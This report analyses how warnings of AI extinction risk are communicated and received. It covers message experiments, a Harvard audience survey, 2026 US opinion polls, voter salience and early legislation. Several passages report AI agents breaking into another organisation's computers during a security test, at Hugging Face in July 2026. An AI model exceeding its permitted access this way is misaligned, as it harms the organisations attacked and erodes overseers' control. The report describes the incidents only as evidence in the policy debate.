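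Comparisons that include a number can also mislead when they don't specify what the number applies to. Price suggests using the rate of serious airline accidents, which he estimates at about one per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. He does not say whether the limit applies to each new model, to each year or to AI as a whole, and the total risk allowed could differ a hundredfold depending on which he means.

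A story makes an unfamiliar danger easy to picture, but each event added to it makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90 percent chance of following from the last, the full sequence has about a 35 percent chance of happening. One specialist interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid accounts of superintelligence are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean they describe the greatest risk.

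A warning can be based on an incident that has already happened instead of a forecast. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, calls for companies to rethink how they secure AI agents. The attack supports that conclusion much more directly than it supports a forecast of extinction.

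### Numbers, words and dates

People disagree about what words such as "unlikely" mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, uses "unlikely" for anything up to 33 percent and "very unlikely" for anything up to 10 percent. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that readers of its reports took such words to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. Readers' interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the number appeared beside the word.

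In a survey at a 2026 Harvard event, "unlikely" meant 5 to 20 percent, and "very unlikely or impossible" meant anything below 5 percent. On that scale, the researchers' median of 10 percent is "unlikely", and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent falls in the same category as zero. A speaker who used only the labels could make either estimate sound like a reason to stop worrying.

Speakers seem to lose little credibility by giving a range. In experiments by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, published in 2020, giving a numerical range around a figure reduced people's trust only slightly, and vaguely saying that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. But those experiments used figures measured or estimated from data, such as unemployment. The range of 0.4 to 10 percent for AI comes from different groups who answered different questions, so it is inaccurate to present it as a margin of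 error. People may also pay most attention to the upper end, as Viscusi's participants did when two sources disagreed.

The same percentage can imply very different risks depending on the time horizon. New Humanist gives Hinton's estimate as 10 percent within 30 years if governments do not regulate AI strongly, but he told the BBC that 10 percent was not unreasonable for potentially a single decade. Spread evenly, the first is about 0.35 percent a year and the second about 1 percent. A headline with only "10 percent" hides this threefold difference and omits the condition about regulation.

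### Testing the effect of extinction headlines

Critics often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim in 2024, with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with the opening lines of each article, about either existential risk, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

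The next table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. The first two rows use a 5-point scale and the last two a 10-point scale. Bold figures remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
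| AI's capability to cause existential harm | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| How serious immediate harms would be | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| How likely immediate harms are | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but there was no consistent sign that they cared less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The only result that supports the critics' view is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

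*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats this as proof that the distraction claim is false. That is too strong, because reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for years. But the experiments do make it hard to argue that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, so that worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms.

### The Harvard audience

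In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, of the physics department, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Audience members gave these estimates on the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

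The rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, and Kestin and Soares counted each range as its midpoint, so the smallest possible rise in the median was 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

These people had chosen to attend a talk on a book that predicts everyone's death, and their median estimate before the talk was already ten times what AI researchers had given in 2023. Half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the comparison, and those who disliked the talk may have been less willing to fill in a second survey. No control group heard a different talk or simply answered twice, so nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the wish to give the answer the speaker seemed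 to want. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. They did not survey the audience again weeks later, so the change may not have lasted.

The talk changed newcomers' estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The groups are tiny, but it makes sense that a talk affects people most when the case is new to them. The newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, which is a little worrying because an hour's talk cannot settle a question that experts have failed to settle in years.

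### What campaigners have tested

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI risk on 1,063 Americans, with three messages for each of six themes. Participants saw repeated sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children and weapons of mass destruction. Existential risk ranked last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

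A forced ranking cannot show whether the message that comes last has any effect, because a person might find all four messages persuasive and still have to reject one. Three sentences are also a small sample of what anyone could say about a theme. One odd message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the results. On an index of willingness to act after reading about a harm, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index seems to be relative, since the top score is exactly 100, so the score for extinction does not mean that 14 percent of people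 would act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

Warnings about extinction ranked last in two countries and under two methods, which makes the finding fairly credible. The results differ on which warning works best, since warnings about jobs ranked first in the United States but not in Britain.

Neither group is neutral. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation and argue for mobilising the public through everyday concerns, which their result supports. Their co-authors work for Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. In its Manifund proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab sought $52,750 for message experiments and promised findings that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. It listed the craigslist Charitable Fund and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation among its recent general donors,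 but the proposal does not show who paid for the trial. Campaigners for AI safety would presumably have preferred to hear that their main warning works, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the low score for extinction.

A more recent test suggests that the evidence offered for the warning matters a great deal. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups whose members turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had never heard of. People who had dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering began to take them seriously.

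Engagious gives no figures and doesn't name a sponsor. It also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the result. Still, the result fits the evidence that people respond to dangers they can picture. It doesn't show whether they were right to be persuaded, and a break-in during a test is weak evidence about extinction.

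Participants in the first round also supported all six proposed measures, including government tests, incident reports and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. This finding may matter more for policy. Conservatives viewed these specific measures more favourably than "more regulation".

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises Johanna Roniger's Oxford master's dissertation, which tested fearful and hopeful messages on 1,200 Americans. Fear was a major driver of support for a pause in AI development. Support for regulation seemed to depend even more on believing that regulation would work than on fear. Roniger cautions against basing firm recommendations on a single study. If her result and Engagious' are right, campaigners for audits and testing have little need to talk about extinction, while campaigners for a pause would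 struggle to avoid it.

Two other experiments show that messages can raise or lower support for regulation. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, found that short explanations raised both concern about AI and support for regulation, though he had only 100 participants and believes that a mass movement is essential. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, studied 2,142 Americans and found that a positive message about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation among those who received it. An industry that wants fewer rules can therefore also use such experiments to choose its messages.

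If the real worry is extinction, a campaign that leads with jobs or data centres may win limits on data centres that do nothing about dangerous models, and its supporters may feel deceived when they learn what it was for. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* concedes that these issues are a long way from the safeguards needed for frontier AI. The post's hope is that laws will widen later, as Britain's online-safety law did after a campaign about children.

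### Distraction and free advertising

Hoes and Gilardi tested individuals, but the distraction objection is also about institutions. A parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, and money spent on one kind of research is not available for another. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a warning from Britain's House of Lords that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks and disinformation, though the Lords did not rule out catastrophe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that experiments with headlines count against distraction in individuals but leave open whether it affects funding and regulators' attention. Testing that would require records of budgets and hearings over several years. Catastrophic and immediate risks compete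 less for resources where one measure, such as incident reporting, addresses both.

Critics also say that the warnings are free advertising, because a product that might destroy the world must be powerful. Price quotes a *Nature* editorial claiming that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this objection into steps and finds the first one, that the warnings encourage investment, doubtful. Investment and talk of extinction did rise together, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both.

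The evidence on investors is limited. The one-day rise in Anthropic's shares does not show why people bought them, and Huang complains that gloom drives investment away. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), Amodei agrees that the public has a negative view of AI, but he blames decades of distrust in companies and governments more than warnings from AI leaders. If the warnings are advertising, they do not seem to have made AI popular. The second half of the objection is weaker still, since several of the same executives have asked for binding rules. Whether those rules would favour their own companies is a separate question.

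### Anxiety and resignation

Frightening people may make them give up. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that reminders of death make people defensive and lead them to minimise or reject the message, and some research on climate change links repeated disaster stories to denial and disengagement. This may explain why messages about extinction do so badly in tests. But participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not reject the warning, since their assessment of the danger rose. Nor did people give up at Harvard, where agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, though that audience was unusually willing.

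*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* claims that public concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, despite more warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues, using data from the same foundation, say that concern has held steady at around 60 percent, so the reported drop is poor evidence that warnings backfire.

None of these experiments tracked anxiety over months, so it is unknown how much warnings harm people who lie awake worrying about the end of the world. The harm may be considerable for a few of them. Roniger's result suggests that warnings would do less harm if they also described a measure that could work, though a speaker who predicts near-certain extinction has trouble doing this honestly.

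### When the predicted disaster doesn't come

A failed prediction of disaster can discredit later warnings, including better ones. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) criticises two 2025 publications, Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the scenario *AI 2027*, for claiming that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. The book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional and sets no date, but many people will remember only the forecast that everyone dies.

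Smaller estimates lose much less credibility when the predicted disaster doesn't happen. Suppose a listener thinks the chance of extinction within three years is either 70 percent, as Williams reportedly said, or 1 percent, and finds the two equally believable. If everyone is still alive after three years, the listener's confidence in the higher figure should fall from 50 to 23 percent. If the higher figure had been 10 percent, confidence in it would fall only from 50 to 48 percent, because both estimates would have made survival likely.

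A long quiet period hardly counts against a warning that gave a small probability, which protects careless forecasters as well as honest ones. The public may still treat a 10 percent warning as a false alarm once the date has passed. The warning would also look like a false alarm if a safety measure had worked, because nobody would see the catastrophe it prevented. Forecasters can reduce the problem by also predicting milestones that others can check.

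### Fear as a licence

New Humanist suggests that some advocates treat preventing an AI catastrophe as a "sacred value", a commitment so absolute that they stop comparing costs and benefits. It adds that Yudkowsky has floated airstrikes on rogue data centres if international regulation fails. In a panic, experts might dismiss court review and expiry dates as dispensable because extinction would be irreversible.

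The magazine offers little evidence of how common this attitude is, and in late 2025 it described AI safety activism as almost monastic. The attack on Altman's home suggests that the wording of warnings matters. If the chance of disaster is 5 percent, and a given act might not reduce it, the ordinary reasons against violence and emergency rule still apply. Staying silent about the risk is not obviously safer, because people who cannot get a hearing through law and politics may turn to other methods.

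### Ridicule and the burden of proof

Price is more worried that people with a reasonable warning will be ridiculed and dismissed. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets argued for hours that cold weather could make the seals fail. One NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, and another asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The company's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven people aboard. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers estimated it at about 1 in 100.

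Price argues that *Nature* showed similar disdain when it called warnings of extinction "fearmongering" and compared them to a magician's trick, without any expertise that could have justified such confidence. He accepts that the cases differ, because the shuttle engineers were talking about a part they had designed. One disaster also cannot show how often ridicule silences good warnings, and nobody seems to have measured this for AI. Ridicule has hardly silenced the warnings about AI, since heads of government have repeated them.

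Price's point about the burden of proof is stronger. Following the philosopher Heather Douglas, he compares an emergency room, which accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with a criminal court, which lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. He thinks that AI risk resembles the first. That seems right for deciding what to discuss and investigate, because a false alarm there wastes only some time and money. Deciding what to forbid is more like the criminal court, because restrictions take something away from people who may have done nothing dangerous. A critic can therefore demand strong evidence for a ban without mocking those who warn of possible disaster.

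### A fair statement of the risk

A fair statement would name the event and the deadline, say who made the estimate and what they assumed, and give low figures as well as high ones. It would admit that the numbers are judgements. It would also describe what AI systems have actually done so far, and it would link the danger to a measure whose benefits and drawbacks people can discuss. For example:

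> Experts disagree about whether AI could wipe out humanity. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records typically put the chance by 2100 at about 1 in 260, and AI experts at about 1 in 33. Researchers surveyed in 2024 typically said 1 in 10, but their question covered a permanent loss of control as well as extinction, and set no deadline. These estimates are judgements, and nobody has a record of getting such questions right. AI systems have broken into other organisations' computers during tests, but none has shown that it could stop people from switching it off. Independent tests before release might catch a dangerous model, though nobody knows how much they would lower the risk, and they would usually delay a safe model by some weeks.

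This takes less than a minute to read aloud. It is too long for a placard but short enough for a newspaper article or a briefing to a minister. A one-sentence version should at least keep the event, the deadline and both ends of the range.

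## What the public believes and how much it matters to voters

Lawmakers learn what the public thinks about AI mostly from opinion polls, and pollsters were unusually busy in September 2026. Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, and on 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Polls for Politico, Reuters, CBS News and AP asked similar questions, with results in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). CNA's *Most US voters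 say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* report two more polls on the subject, which ended in October.

| Poll, dates and sample | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September, US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
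| Same poll | Which concerns you more? | 52% humans using AI to harm humanity, 33% autonomous AI agents doing so |
| Same poll | What should US AI companies do? (four options) | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
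| Same poll | Is AI good enough, so that development should pause, or should it continue because of the benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Will AI models harm people? | Most worry that models will act on their own to do so, and more worry about misuse; most want to slow development, not stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September, 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be a good or a bad thing? | 55% good, 13% bad |
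| AP-NORC, September, US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 30 September–5 October, 3,526 registered voters | Could AI get out of control and risk the future of humankind? | 62% yes |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | How great is the risk that the growth of AI leads to human extinction? | 33% "high risk" |

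### Why the results differ

In polls taken within a few weeks of each other, 73, 63, 62 and 33 percent of Americans appeared to fear for humanity. Much of the difference comes from the questions asked. People can be concerned about a danger they think unlikely, just as most people who buy fire insurance don't expect a fire. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent, the median American answer in the survey by Coleman and colleagues, could honestly tell Quinnipiac that they are somewhat concerned and tell Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control, but would probably not call the risk high.

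The polls differ less on how many people are seriously worried. Quinnipiac found that 38 percent were very concerned, Politico found that 37 percent called the risk significant or almost certain, and ABC found that 33 percent called it high. About a third of Americans therefore seem to take the danger very seriously, and roughly another third worry to some degree.

The strongest answer option in Politico's poll, "almost certain", is hard to interpret because the question asked how great the risk is. Some respondents may have meant only that there is almost certainly a risk. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) takes the answer to mean that 17 percent of Americans believe AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, with Trump and Harris voters equally likely to say so.

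The answer options matter even more when pollsters ask what to do about AI. Politico offered only a pause or continued development, so people who wanted slower development had to pick one of those or say "don't know". Quinnipiac also offered slowing down, which was more popular than stopping. If the 30 percent who chose stopping in Quinnipiac's poll would all have chosen Politico's pause, the other 18 points of Politico's 48 percent came from people who might have preferred something milder. Politico also attached a reason to each option, so respondents who wanted a pause but did not think today's AI is good enough had no suitable answer.

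The 30 percent want companies to stop until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems. That could take weeks or decades, depending on what they count as an evaluation, so even they do not all support a long halt. In September 2023, 63 percent of voters said that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. But that poll asked about a technology that did not exist, and stopping it would have taken nothing away from anyone at the time.

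Almost everyone supports safety when the question mentions no drawback. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent said that guardrails for AI were important. Slightly fewer, 86 percent, supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81 percent put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14 percent chose innovation. In Reuters/Ipsos polling, 73 percent chose safe and responsible development over staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 percent chose staying ahead.

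These answers suggest that most Americans would accept slower progress, and that the race with China worries them less than it worries politicians. In December 2025 Fox News found that 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep the country ahead of rivals like China. The 2023 poll in Vox presented the China argument in five different ways, and a majority rejected it every time. However, slower development is hardly a drawback for the 64 percent who think AI is developing too fast. A harder test would name a loss the respondent might suffer, such as a two-year delay in a medical treatment. None of these questions did that, so the polls are better evidence of support for audits and testing than for a pause of several years.

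### Have the warnings changed minds?

The timing of the September polls could have inflated the results. Politico's interviews began the day after Amodei's essay appeared, and 69 percent of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown.

Yet belief in the danger seems to have changed little. In October, 62 percent of voters said AI could risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025, before this year's break-ins and resignations, according to CNA. Over the same period, Reuters/Ipsos found that the share of voters who thought the government should not use AI to choose military targets rose from 49 to 57 percent. If the warnings had greatly raised the number of people who fear for humanity, the poll would probably have detected that too.

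Older surveys also found widespread worry. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that in July 2023, 72 percent of 1,001 voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. About three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The AI Policy Institute, which favours a cautious approach, was behind that poll, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. But Fox News (2026), which has no such interest, found in January 2026 that 6 in 10 registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too fast, close to AP-NORC's figure in September. Because their questions differed, these polls cannot show a precise trend, but they do show that most Americans were already uneasy before the insiders spoke out.

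General feelings about AI change faster. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 49 percent of Americans viewed AI favourably and 41 percent unfavourably in December 2025, but that by September 2026 only 42 percent viewed it favourably and 51 percent unfavourably. Opinion had mostly recovered by early October. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports 46 percent favourable and 45 percent unfavourable. Among Republicans, net favourability rose from slightly negative to 15 points positive in a month. President Trump had met the heads of AI companies shortly before the October interviews, so some Republicans may have followed his lead. However, results for a single party are less reliable than those for the whole sample.

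Even the effect of age is uncertain. In Fox's January poll, voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say that AI was moving too fast. In AP-NORC's September poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. Young people may have become more worried between the two polls, but the samples also differed, since Fox interviewed only registered voters.

The share of Americans who believe AI could endanger humanity has stayed about the same through more than a year of alarming news. Either their opinion is settled or they have not thought about it much. Many know little about the debate, which suggests the second. In Navigator Research's October survey, 83 percent of respondents did not know who Amodei was and 65 percent did not know who Altman was, less than a month after both had called for a slowdown.

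### How much AI weighs with voters

A voter can believe that AI might end humanity and still choose a candidate because of food prices. Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues, and polls on a single subject cannot measure it. Fox News (2026) found in May that 77 percent of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, but respondents did not have to say which issues they considered more urgent.

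Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks people to pick the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. Only 7 percent of Americans included AI in December 2025. The share rose to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in early October, the largest increase this year for any issue on the list. AI now ranks about level with crime and taxes but still far behind the cost of living (61 percent), jobs and the economy (44 percent) and health care (41 percent).

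Two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in the same October survey, up from 60 percent in December. The share who called AI a priority tripled over the same period. The warnings and break-ins may therefore have changed how much people care about AI more than what they think of it. Nobody can separate their effect from that of the election campaign, in which candidates in several states argued about data centres.

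Exit polls from the November elections give a higher figure. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, cite an NBC News poll in which 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters.

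The question behind the 56 percent figure was about data centres, the buildings that house the computers. A voter could object to one for its noise alone, so the figure isn't evidence of concern about AI risk. Voters could also call as many issues crucial as they liked, whereas Navigator allowed only five. Issues including the economy, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher in the exit polls. In CBS News (2026), majorities of young voters, Latinos and women said the cost of living was crucial to their vote.

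Opposition to data centres did not necessarily decide how people voted. Most Republicans told CBS they did not want a new data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) gives the issue more weight. It describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which people who opposed a local data centre were more likely to favour Democrats, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. The researchers suggest only that the issue may have contributed to the result. The survey cannot show more than that, because people who already disliked Trump may also have turned against the data centres he praised.

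Voters who care about AI may also not know which party to reward. In Navigator's October survey, 44 percent trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20 percent on immigration and 26 percent on jobs and the economy. ABC found that 49 percent trusted neither party on AI. This weakens the pressure on politicians for now, but it also means either party could still gain from the issue.

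### Extinction, jobs and electricity bills

Little of the anger about data centres seems to come from fear of extinction. In the August survey, 65 percent opposed a data centre in their community. When respondents explained their views in their own words, 28 percent of answers mentioned the environment, 15 percent mentioned quality of life, such as noise, and 10 percent mentioned utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or its makers, and these respondents may not all have been thinking of a catastrophe. One of them wanted the technology "proven safe" before companies deploy it on a massive scale, which could refer to many kinds of harm.

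People answer differently when they choose from a list. When Boudreau's survey listed possible problems with data centres, 44 percent picked energy use and higher bills, and 38 percent picked water. Bills were much less prominent in the open answers. A list can remind people of worries they would not have raised themselves, so a pollster who listed extinction would probably find more concern about it than the open answers show.

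When surveys list several dangers of AI, extinction generally ranks below more familiar ones. The next table shows the share of Americans in the ABC poll who saw a "high risk" of each.

| Possible result of the growth of AI | "High risk" |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
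| Human extinction | 33% |

This is a ranking by likelihood, so it does not show that people care least about extinction. AI has already hacked computer systems, so we should expect fewer people to think extinction is as likely. But the answers help explain which concerns voters raise with politicians. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 62 percent feared for the future of humankind. Jobs were already a leading worry in August 2025, when 71 percent feared that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025). In that poll, 77 percent also worried that AI could be used to stir up political chaos.

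Some polls make it impossible to separate fear of catastrophe from more ordinary worries about AI. Navigator asked people for their two greatest concerns about AI, and 44 percent chose its effect on safety and security, the most popular answer. That option covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so someone worried about phone scams would have chosen the same answer as someone who feared extinction. Quinnipiac's question about misuse has a similar problem, because "harm to humanity" could mean an engineered virus to one respondent and a flood of fake videos to another.

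The AP-NORC poll results give more support to people who warn of losing control of AI. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation. Respondents did not have to choose between the first two goals, so the results don't show which they would give up.

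Nearly all these surveys found distrust of AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. CBS News (2026) found in May that large majorities thought companies encourage the use of AI to gain power for themselves and to replace human workers. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that voters in competitive congressional districts also thought the companies had too much influence on lawmakers.

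Despite this distrust, about half of the people in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction were sincere, while 26 percent thought they were marketing their products. Someone who dislikes the companies can easily believe that they are building something dangerous, but may also want tighter rules for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Support for regulation is therefore a poor measure of how many voters accept premise 1.

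### What drives support for regulation

The most detailed attempt to separate these motives comes from Germany. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people aged 14 and over, conducted for the German government in June 2023. Interviewers asked whether there should be legal requirements for AI. They also asked about age, education, voting intention, interest in AI, knowledge of the European Union's planned AI law, and specific hopes and fears, including the fear that AI will become uncontrollable.

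Cremaschi and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from one answer to others that it helps predict. A computer searched for the arrows that best fitted the data, and repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the survey to see which ones were reliable. They then measured how much each answer says about support for legal requirements with the index

*S* = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) / Var(*Y*)

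where *Y* is support and *X* is another answer. The index is 0 if knowing *X* does not help to predict support, and 1 if *X* predicts it perfectly. As an invented example, suppose that half the public thinks existing rules are adequate and the other half does not, and that 65 percent of the first group and 95 percent of the second want legal requirements. Overall support is 80 percent, and the index is 0.15² / (0.8 × 0.2), or about 0.14. Even a gap of 30 points between the groups would therefore account for only a seventh of the variation.

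In the real data, support depended strongly on people's political alignment and on whether they thought the planned European rules were too strict, appropriate or not strict enough. Whether they had heard of the rules depended mainly on how interested they were in AI and how actively they looked for information.

The link with views of the European rules is not very surprising, since someone who considers a law too strict is less likely to want legal requirements. The network analysis also doesn't establish what causes what. Cremaschi and colleagues decided in advance that political views could influence opinions about AI but not the reverse. Still, their result makes it doubtful that frightening people about AI is the only or best way to increase support for a law. Earlier studies they review similarly suggest that support tends to rise when people learn about specific risks, such as surveillance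 or discrimination by automated systems.

Views on AI differ by party in the United States too. Majorities in both parties supported stricter government regulation of AI in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, but the share was 80 percent among Democrats and 61 percent among Republicans. In the ABC poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Trump has called the warnings a hoax, and if his supporters come to see concern about AI as a Democratic cause, the agreement on regulation may not last.

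Other countries have had fewer polls on the danger to humanity. A KPMG study across 17 countries, which Axios reported in 2023, found that 71 percent of people thought AI regulation was necessary. In a separate survey, 62 percent of British adults wanted laws on the use of AI. Neither figure concerns extinction. Confidence that governments could regulate AI varied widely in the KPMG study, from 86 percent in China and 70 percent in India to 49 percent in the United States and 45 percent in Britain.

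American confidence has not improved since. In Fox's January poll, 63 percent of voters had little or no faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and in May two-thirds told CBS that government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure appropriate use. When Navigator let people pick up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts outside government and industry, 33 percent chose a new federal agency, and 21 percent each chose AI companies and an international organisation. Laws that require audits by licensed outsiders fit these preferences well, and much better than a permanent ban that governments would have to enforce through a treaty, even among people who fear superintelligence.

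## How lawmakers are reached and what they have done

Premise 4 is that political pressure makes protective measures more likely. For this to happen, someone has to turn voters' worry into a letter, a meeting, a march or a donation, and legislators then have to act on it. By early December 2026, the United States had seen a great deal of this activity but little legislation. Three states had laws on frontier AI, the White House had a voluntary accord with the companies, and Congress had several serious bills but had passed none.

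### From open letters to a resignation

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading company stopped. The one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May. By September the Office of Sen. Blumenthal had proposed a framework that would have made developers of sophisticated general-purpose models register with an independent body, test models before release and report harmful incidents. The letters may have helped to put licensing on the agenda, but three years later Congress has not enacted it.

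In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. House members George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, then introduced a bill that "responds directly" to the statement, according to Whitesides's office in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

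This is the clearest case of a letter leading to a bill, though the press release also cites an AI system's break-in the month before. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, would track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. CAISI's evaluators could ask companies how much of this work is not reviewed by a human. The people who signed the statement wanted a way to control the pace, but the bill would only measure it.

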